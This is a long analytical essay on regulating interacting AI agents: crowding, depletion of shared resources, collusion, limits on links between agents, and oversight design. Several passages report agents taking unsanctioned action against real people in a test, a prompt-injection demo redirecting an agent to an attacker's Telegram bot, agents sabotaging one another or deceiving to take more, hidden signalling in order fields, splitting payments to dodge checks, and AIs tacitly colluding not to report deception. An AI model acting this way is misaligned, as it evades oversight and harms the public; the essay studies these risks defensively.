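Crowding happens when more agents try to use something than it can serve. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied it with seven small language models competing for a resource whose capacity, C, was between one and six agents. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If no more than C agents tried, those that tried gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource overloaded, and those that tried lost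 a point while the others gained one. The agents didn't know C or the number of agents, N.

Johnson compared five designs. The simplest agents tried with a fixed probability. More sophisticated ones ran on several different models that forecast demand from recent rounds, and they gradually adjusted how closely they followed the forecast. The most sophisticated could also sense one another and form groups.

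The best design depended on the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N. The simplest agents overloaded the resource least often when the ratio was below about 0.5, and the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it when the ratio was above about 0.6. Johnson gives the example of seven electric cars. If they share two charging stations, the ratio is 0.29 and identical, cheap software is best. If they share five, the ratio is 0.71 and varied models that learn work better.

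The difference can be large. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated design overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time. If seven agents each try with probability 1/7, the chance that two or more try at once is only

$$1-\left(\tfrac67\right)^7-7\cdot\tfrac17\left(\tfrac67\right)^6\approx 0.26.$$

But this comparison favours the simple agents. Somebody had to set their probability of trying to exactly C/N, while the other agents did not know C or N. The benefit may therefore come from the right limit on use, not from simplicity. A regulator could apply the same remedy by capping how often each agent may try, or the operator could add capacity.

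Contact between agents can reduce this kind of crowding. When Johnson's seven agents formed groups, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own, which limited how many would rush in together. In runs with 15 agents, grouping lowered the rate of overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. However, Johnson's code produced the groups, and it is unknown whether deployed agents would form them unprompted.

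### Agents that reason alike

Crowding can also occur when there is plenty of room. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents commute on two identical roads for 60 rounds. The agents all ran on GPT-5.4 mini and could not communicate. If n of the N commuters choose a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and in most conditions it also received a daily message.

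| Daily message to all agents | Average share on the busier road | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 73% | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 63% | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 97% | 95 |

Adding the one-sentence warning raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. The warning gave each agent a sensible reason to stay where it was, because the emptier road would soon be full if the others moved to it. But all 50 agents had the same model and the same message, so nearly all of them reasoned this way and stayed. The emptier road remained empty, and the next day's message set off the same reasoning. When Ezaki and colleagues extended these runs to 100 rounds, none of them recovered.

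This crowding is not a hidden agreement, because colluders gain from their arrangement and nearly all of these agents had trips about 35 minutes longer than an even split would have given them. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent there could cut that to 26.4 by switching alone.

The regulator has no link to cut here, and withholding the daily message would not help. Without the message, nearly all the agents that had a slow trip switched roads the next day, so the crowd moved back and forth between roads and trips averaged 96 minutes.

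Sending different messages to different agents works better. When agents saw only yesterday's times, about 70% of them chose the less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those that received the tip and warning. If a share w of the agents gets the warning and the rest get the times, the roads should balance when

$$0.70(1-w)+0.04w=0.50,$$

which gives a w of about 0.30. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents did and 95 when all of them did.

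More varied decision-makers may also help. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the messages and others did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced, though Ezaki and colleagues did not test this directly. Mixed groups with five agents and 15 people averaged 61 minutes. Those with 15 agents and five people averaged 71, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so a firm that sent an agent would have done worse than one that sent a person. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that combined different AI models. Groups running entirely on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted to the warning in the same direction, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively.

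Better reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, trips under the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even when given the tip without the warning.

A charge for using the busier road might do little either, since these agents were already passing up a saving of 69 minutes. The simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) is more encouraging. AI agents there crowded together on the first day, but whether they continued depended on the market's prices, capacities and ratings. But the paper also cites experiments in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded being different, while language models stayed as similar as before.

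### When everyone acts on the same good news

The warning in the road experiment had a misleading effect, but accurate information can cause the same problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. The larger server, A, had recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents had one last chance to finish their jobs. They couldn't exchange messages or see each other's choices. All nine received a record showing that A was working again.

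If m agents choose A and the rest choose the smaller server, B, the number of jobs completed is

$$\min(m,6)+\min(9-m,2).$$

The best result is eight jobs, for example with seven agents on A and two on B. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability, they can average at most 7.40 jobs, when that probability is about 0.74. With four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents chose A. A completed six jobs and turned away the rest, while B went unused. An agent choosing A then had a six-in-nine chance of success but would have been certain to succeed on B.

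Telling GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 how many agents were competing did not solve the problem. Ezaki and colleagues then gave agents random numbers without saying what the numbers were for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed by two of the models.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
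| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups, agents chose A about as often with different numbers as with a common one. The gain came from the differences within each group, which led some members to choose A and others B. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and always chose A unless they had a rule for using them. With a rule, they spread out, averaging 7.33 jobs when it sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose freely, and 7.46 when it also sent the rest to A.

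Crowding on server A was harmless when only six jobs were left, or when the agents could try again in a second round. The regulator would therefore need to compare demand with what the chosen server can handle before the deadline, as well as check whether agents act alike. Ezaki and colleagues also suggest a coordinator that sees every pending job and assigns each one to a server. In this case the remedy adds links, because the coordinator would give the agents a common hub.

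### Shared reserves that agents use up

Overusing a renewable resource today also leaves less for tomorrow. Cutting links can make overuse worse by preventing agents from agreeing to hold back. It can have the same effect in the worked model when each agent's activity hurts the others.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with language models, a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

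After each month's catch, the agents learned how much everyone had taken and could discuss it. Most of the 15 models still failed. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for four of the more successful models, overuse, measured as the share of the agents' choices that exceeded the sustainable limit, rose by 22%. In most conversations, agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

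Better information also extended survival, by four months on average. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory with the sustainable limit and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. A regulator that had cut the links between agents could still send them such a message.

Newer models have the same weakness when they cannot communicate. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four electricity users that shared an energy reserve. In each run, four copies of one model controlled the users. The researchers instructed each copy to keep its own service going and warned it that heavy use could reduce later supply for everyone. Together, the users needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

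When the reserve could regain at least 11 kWh per round, all three models tested kept it close to or above its most productive level, half full. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, they effectively emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The users then had to buy energy from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the runs, so the agents were harming their own later service.

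The agents could have avoided draining the reserve with little sacrifice. Each needed 2.75 kWh per round, and a quota of 2.29 kWh would have kept the reserve at its most productive level, leaving aside wear. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the failure. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if their discount factor was 0.95 but drain it if it was 0.90, and the agents behaved like the less patient users. More reasoning greatly reduced the damage with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but did not help the GPT or Grok models. The researchers did not test whether communication would have helped.

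Asking individual firms to show restraint is unlikely to be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents that limit their use of a shared resource soon lose out to agents that don't. It recommends monitoring, enforceable quotas and sanctions that increase with repeated violations. A charge per unit, as in the worked model, would also give isolated agents a reason to use less. Both remedies work whether or not the agents can communicate, provided someone can measure what each agent takes.

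### What kind of communication helps?

Communication helps agents that would all benefit from the same choice. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study in which groups of four different models played the stag hunt, a game where cooperation gives the highest payoff but is risky unless the others cooperate too. Letting the agents exchange one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) covers four games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. When agents could exchange messages, the rate at which they changed their action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, and average payoffs rose in every game.

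Who can read the messages also matters. In the group experiments of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation averaged 59% without communication, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private ones. Gemini cooperated less with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). The paper attributes the difference to side deals and unenforceable promises made in private, whereas public messages establish norms that agents follow. A regulator might therefore do better to close private channels and keep a public one, although a public board can also spread the kind of cheating that agents copied from each other in Vaid's experiments.

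Public communication does not stop an agent determined to free-ride. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) found that honest agents used messages to coordinate, while deceptive ones used them to hide that they were taking more. Deception failed when agents could refuse to cooperate with a particular partner, but it benefited the deceivers in a public-goods game, where nobody can be excluded from the benefit. Rationing a shared reserve is closer to the public-goods game unless someone can cut off an agent that takes too much.

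Messages can cause harm even between honest agents. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as arms races and medical malpractice. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game in which each player chooses once. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

The researchers then tried five changes to the rules with six of the models by describing each change in the prompt. Binding contracts raised the rate of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points on average. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised it by 31 points.

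The exception was chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, but if neither does, they crash and both suffer badly. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. An agent that expects the other to give way does best by pressing on, and when both expect that, they crash. Two agents bidding for the last of a scarce resource could be in this position. A mediator can avoid the problem by telling one to go ahead and the other to wait. The different numbers served a similar purpose for the agents choosing between servers.

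These results show how models respond to contracts and mediators described in prompts. They come mostly from models playing against themselves. When different models played each other, the rate of best outcomes was about 6 points lower.

### One agent acting alone

Some harm involves only one agent. In July 2026, agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters for the test. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

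If an agent can attack a system by itself, cutting its links to other agents removes neither its ability nor its reason to attack. The relevant limits are on which websites and computers it can reach, how much it can spend, and which actions need a person's approval. These limits restrict the agent's connections to the outside world, which Myerson's graph does not include.

A charge is a weaker tool here. It works for the automated phone campaign that agent 1 would run alone, because somebody can count the calls and the firm pays for each one. But it is poorly suited to a break-in, because the operator may not know that the agent is planning one, and a single success could cost more than the firm can pay.

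### Does isolation still limit the scale of damage?

Cutting links does keep accidents small when the damage would otherwise spread from agent to agent. An isolated agent cannot recruit others, pass on a flaw it has found in someone's software or spread a habit of cheating. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, for example, a group of agents can be too small to sustain its own growth.

The argument is weaker when separate agents share a cause of failure. Suppose each of the twelve agents has a 1% chance of doing serious damage in a given month. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 11%, and the chance that all twelve fail together is practically zero. Now suppose they all run on the same model, and any message that makes one fail makes them all fail. The chance of any damage falls to 1%, but if it happens, all twelve agents cause it at once. The expected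 number of failures is 0.12 per month in both cases. Cutting the links between the agents does not make their failures independent, but using different models might.

The 50 commuting agents are an example of this second kind of failure, since they were already isolated from each other and still crowded onto one road. Isolation also prevents an agent that notices a problem during an accident from warning the others. A regulator worried about scale would do better to limit every agent, linked or not, for example by capping how many calls each may make or how many computers each may reach. Twelve simultaneous failures could then do at most twelve times the damage that the cap allows from one.

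## What limits on links cost and how they could be applied

Removing a link also stops whatever useful work the agents did over it. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from teams of agents that serve a single firm.

### What teams lose when they talk less

Teams of language models often exchange more messages than they need. In a common design called multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, six agents send 30 messages per round and 100 agents would send 9,900. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026), each agent hears from only two others per round, which reduces these numbers to 12 and 200. A formula chooses the two, favouring senders that have been reliable, are confident, disagree with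 the receiver and send shorter messages.

Gou and Liu tested six GPT-3.5-turbo agents on 300 questions from each of three sets, covering mathematics, logic and common sense. They report that the agents were more accurate than in full debate and processed less text. They also cite earlier work in which fixed sparse graphs kept or improved accuracy. Fewer messages can help because a flawed argument has fewer chances to spread. But GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones may gain less.

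These savings are possible without separating any agents. Gou and Liu's analysis of when agents reach agreement assumes that the links used over every few rounds, taken together, connect the whole team. Those links therefore form a single component, so in Myerson's model the total that colluders could gain would be unchanged. The experiment supports removing redundant links, but it isn't evidence that a team could be split with little loss.

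Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied agents that do need each other's information. They first gave one agent a whole problem. Then they split the information in half between two copies of the same model, so that neither could solve the problem alone, and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. The "tax" is the single agent's average score minus the pair's.

Across 32 tasks, the weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo score. The loss was steadily smaller for more capable models, but even the best lost something. Agents stated facts that neither of them had, failed to ask for what they were missing, didn't combine the two halves, and accepted answers without checking them. Instructions targeting these four failures recovered a substantial part of the loss.

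Larger groups have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, in which some members held decisive facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

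Inside one firm, it may therefore be better to give one agent all the information than to link two agents that each have half. Colluders that have to pool private figures presumably face the same difficulty in combining information, but this difficulty will protect the public less as models improve.

Anthropic also compared agents that shared a forum with agents that worked separately, all searching for security flaws in open-source software. The 45 agents with a forum found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write). The separate agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The forum group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents about three. The comparison is uneven, though, because Anthropic told the separate agents where to look and let the others search anywhere. About half of the forum group's finds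 were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found similar numbers per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods together found 275 different flaws.

Other work can fail badly when agents have no channel between them. When Anthropic's agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules.

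In another experiment, three copies of a model had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program and didn't initially know about each other. They began sabotaging each other's work. Many of the conflicts ended after agents left apologies and explanations in shared files, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A regulator that closed every improvised channel would also have blocked these messages.

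### Why rival firms are different

A firm that removes a link between its own agents bears any loss itself, and it can measure the effect and restore the link if the work suffers. Rival firms cannot move all their information into one agent, because each wants to keep its costs and customers private. A link between their agents may be the only practical way to combine that information.

Firms may also value a link because it helps them collude. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 use theirs to warn each other about fraud, which is worth 20 a month to their firms, and to fix prices, which earns the firms 50 a month and costs buyers 80. The firms would truthfully report that losing the link would cost them 70. But buyers would save 80, so removing it would produce a net gain of 10. The regulator would need separate estimates of the link's effects on the firms and on everyone else, and tests of how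 accurately a team answers questions provide neither.

Limits on links between agents may cause little disruption for now. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which researchers wrote for the Australian government, draws on consultations with a selection of companies in mid-2026. It had not yet found organisations deliberately connecting agents across several business functions. Limits would be more disruptive once firms had built their operations around such connections.

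### Which agents to keep apart

The regulator could start by working out what agents could do together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system with a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, certain capabilities, when present together, provide others. Starting from a set of capabilities, one applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The starting set is unsafe if this process reaches a forbidden capability.

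Two safe agents can be unsafe together. Suppose that capabilities u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> together provide a forbidden capability f, and that there are no other rules. An agent with only u<sub>1</sub> and an agent with only u<sub>2</sub> are each safe, but together they can reach f, which testing each agent separately would miss.

An unsafe set of capabilities is minimal if removing any one of them makes it safe. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe if and only if their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set.

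The theorem assumes that the group pools everything it has. If agents can pool capabilities only along links, directly or through others, then each group that can do so lies within a single component. Adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe, so checking each component as a whole also covers every smaller group inside it. This gives a rule for choosing cuts: no component may hold a minimal unsafe set. If A<sub>i</sub> is the set of agent i's capabilities, then for every component C and every minimal unsafe set B,

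$$B\ \not\subseteq\ \bigcup_{i\in C}A_i.$$

For example, suppose agent 1 holds residents' personal details, agent 2 can imitate voices, agent 3 can place calls in bulk, and agent 4 can open payment accounts. The regulator wants to prevent two crimes. Mass impersonation by phone requires agents 1, 2 and 3, and opening accounts in residents' names requires agents 1 and 4.

If all four agents are linked, removing the link between agents 1 and 4 does not help, because agent 2 or 3 can pass the details on. Isolating agent 4 and leaving the path 1-2-3 also fails, even though the pairs 1-2 and 2-3 would each pass a check on their own. Of the 15 ways to divide four agents into groups, nine satisfy the rule.

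To choose among them, the regulator needs to know what each link is worth. Suppose the useful work done is worth 10 on link 1-2, 6 on 1-4, 4 on 3-4, 3 on 2-3, 2 on 1-3 and 1 on 2-4. The table compares several divisions, each keeping all the links between agents in the same group.

| Groups | Links removed | Useful work kept | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 26 | No |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 3 | 15 | No |
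| {1}, {2,3,4} | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 4 | 14 | Yes |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The best safe division is into {1,2} and {3,4}, although isolating agent 1 takes fewer cuts. A computer can check all of the roughly 4.2 million ways to divide twelve agents, but checking every division becomes impossible for hundreds of agents. The regulator could also remove a capability. If agent 1 did not need residents' details, deleting them would make the fully linked group safe without removing any links.

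Checking a proposed division is quick because Spera's process takes time roughly proportional to the size of the list of rules. The regulator would have to repeat the check whenever an agent gained a new tool. For instance, if agent 2 learned to place calls in bulk, the group {1,2} would become unsafe.

Writing the list is harder, because the rule protects only against dangerous combinations that someone has thought of. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so such combinations are common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

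The rule is also a poor guide for preventing price-fixing. Almost any two rival sellers can fix prices, so the rule would put every seller in a separate component. The regulator would instead need to limit the size of components for a population of agents that can sustain its own growth only above a critical size.

### Who could impose the limits

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* divides deployments into three tiers by the governance their agents share. In the first, one organisation runs every agent and can remove any link. In the second, several organisations' agents meet in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority and a firm can control only what its own agents do.

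For the twelve firms, a platform that carried all the messages would be best placed to apply the rule about components, because it could see the graph and block a link directly. But it would see only its own channels, and it might be reluctant to restrict them for fear of losing business.

The firms could also agree on limits themselves, but they would profit from collusion, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the shared agreement make controls against it compulsory. Rivals that meet to decide which of their agents may talk to each other could also collude in person. A regulator can bind all the firms in its jurisdiction, but it would probably need the platform's records to check whether they complied.

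Even a well-run platform can miss a link. The same framework describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs where hidden instructions made an agent add a new chat connection and answer messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. Firms can reduce this risk by letting their agents connect only to approved services and by testing whether an outsider can get them to connect to others. On the open internet, where no platform can block links, a regulator would have to require firms to take these steps.

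### How much isolation is workable?

Agents without direct links can still reach each other through the outside world. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) therefore proposes insulating agents' markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect.

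This conflicts with the reason for having the market. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They think full insulation would offer strong protection but limit economic realism, so they favour a "permeable" environment in which operators define, monitor and control every channel.

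They also warn that human checks may fail at high volumes. If each of the twelve agents made one payment a minute and each check took two minutes, 24 people would have to be checking payments at all times. Checking only the largest 1% of payments would take about a quarter of one person's time, but agents could then avoid checks by splitting large payments into small ones.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define permeability as the extent to which events inside the agents' markets affect the outside world, and vice versa. They consider a completely sealed market useless, though they expect that some high-risk sectors may require firms to test agents in a sealed market first. No single participant controls permeability. If eleven firms kept their agents inside the approved channels and the twelfth let its agent relay messages to a public website, information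 from all twelve could get out. Each firm has a reason to open such a channel if it brings in business, so careful firms need assurance that the others will be careful too.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes dividing a market into smaller ones separated by firewalls. An agent that runs code, for example, could not directly contact one with access to data. Its request would have to pass through a slow, monitored gateway. This suits the rule about capabilities because it can separate capabilities that are dangerous in combination without ending all trade between the smaller markets.

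If a gateway between the groups {1,2} and {3,4} passes everything on, all four agents are still in one component, so the protection depends on what the gateway blocks. It might let agent 1 hire agent 3 to make calls to the public about a sale, but block residents' details and imitated voices.

### Restricting what a message can contain

A platform can also keep a link and limit what agents send over it. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes message formats that allow only information relevant to the task, with limits or filters on free-form chat. An order for supplies might contain a product code, a quantity, a price and a delivery date, with no field for comments.

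Agents could still hide information in such an order. If the quantity can be anything from 1 to 100, the price can end in any number of cents, and delivery can be on any of 30 days, those three fields allow 300,000 combinations. A bid-rigging ring of twelve could name its next winner with a number from 1 to 12, which would fit in the cents alone. The agents would first need a shared code. They might have agreed on one earlier, or they might be able to guess it if they run on the same model. Requiring prices in whole dollars would prevent them from using the cents, but *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that agents could also signal through the timing and sequence of their actions.

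Strict formats can make it harder for honest agents to clear up misunderstandings. One firm might use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a shared format doesn't prevent such misunderstandings, and without free-form chat an agent cannot ask what the other means. It therefore recommends that the firms also agree on what important terms mean.

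Restrictions on messages could also make it harder for an agent to report a colluding group it belongs to, which would make any offer of leniency for reporting less effective. The platform could avoid this by giving every agent a separate channel to the regulator.

Other changes target collusion that needs no messages. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests having agents act without seeing one another's current moves, as in a sealed-bid auction, and giving them only delayed or combined figures about their rivals. It also suggests changing the names agents see so that they cannot form stable partnerships. The platform would need to keep a private record of the agents' identities to sanction repeated collusion.

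### Could separated AI systems still cooperate?

Limits on links would achieve little if capable AI systems could cooperate without links. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that it is possible to make collusion unlikely even among systems far more capable than people. The argument, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restated in 2025, concerns systems that answer questions and propose plans. The goal is to get trustworthy answers from a group of systems when people cannot fully trust any one of them.

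According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the colluders are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see one another's actions, and can succeed even if some members drop out. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different systems, giving some of them the task of finding faults in the others' answers, and connecting them with a sparse communication graph. They can also use fixed models that handle each problem without any memory of earlier ones. A deceptive answer would then go unchallenged only if every critic went along with it.

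Suppose 20 critics each have a 10% chance of exposing a deception. The chance that none of them exposes it is about 12% if they act independently, but 90% if they are copies that always make the same choice. The argument therefore depends on the systems being different as well as separate.

The twelve sellers meet few of Drexler's conditions. They deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's prices, and can profit from collusion that some firms refuse to join. Anthropic ran pricing games with three to eight sellers in a similar position. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the cent through a public list. Drexler's argument is therefore more relevant to a group of AI systems that check each other's work than to a market.

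One argument against relying on separation is that competition would make it too hard to maintain. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, starts from the premise that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people do. They might, for example, combine their utility functions (numerical descriptions of their goals) and merge into a single agent. Coordination would then be important to an AI's competitiveness, and a safety method that prevented it would put its users at a disadvantage. Dai's example is an AI that lets people shut it down, which seemingly could not merge with one that does not. By the same reasoning, firms that isolated their agents would lose business to firms that didn't.

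A binding rule would remove that disadvantage among the firms it covers, though not against competitors abroad. Merging may also be harder than assumed, because each AI would need goals that it could state precisely and the other could verify, and language models may not have such goals. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested often failed even to combine two halves of a simple problem. But the loss was smaller for more capable models, and agents can coordinate through ordinary messages without merging, so this difficulty may matter less over time.

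Other critics argue that very capable AIs would ally against humans without exchanging any messages. Suppose several systems are each told to report the others' deceptions, but all of them would do better if none reported than if all did. Each could work out how the others reason, and stay silent if it expected them to stay silent too. People could not join this arrangement because they could not predict the systems well enough. The critics add that systems much more capable than their designers could find a way around incentives that the designers thought made reporting the best choice.

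Drexler's best reply is that a model would gain nothing from an alliance if it checks one answer, keeps no memory and has no goal beyond its task. The critics can respond that training might produce broader goals by accident. Firms also have commercial reasons to build agents with memories and long-term aims, and the twelve sellers' agents would probably have both.

Giving systems opposing rewards is another defence, but the rewards have to be almost exactly opposed. If an auditor earns 10 for reporting a deception and the deceiver earns 30 for escaping, the deceiver could pay the auditor 20 to stay silent, and each would be 10 better off. No such deal is possible if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Separation still helps when rewards are less strictly opposed, because two systems without a channel or a means of payment would have to arrive at the deal by guessing.

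A more ordinary version of the worry depends directly on links. AI systems can exchange offers much faster than people can, so someone who tries to play two of them against each other may find that they have already agreed on better terms with each other. Slowing or closing the channel between them would reduce this advantage.

Evidence from current models is mixed. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started a software project at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their copies of the code the same name. Such similarity could help agents coordinate without a communication channel. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

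Anthropic's agents were all Claude models, while Drexler's proposal relies on systems that differ from one another. A more direct test of the proposal would use different models with opposing rewards, no memory and no communication channel between them, and check whether the critics still let deceptive answers through as the models became more capable.
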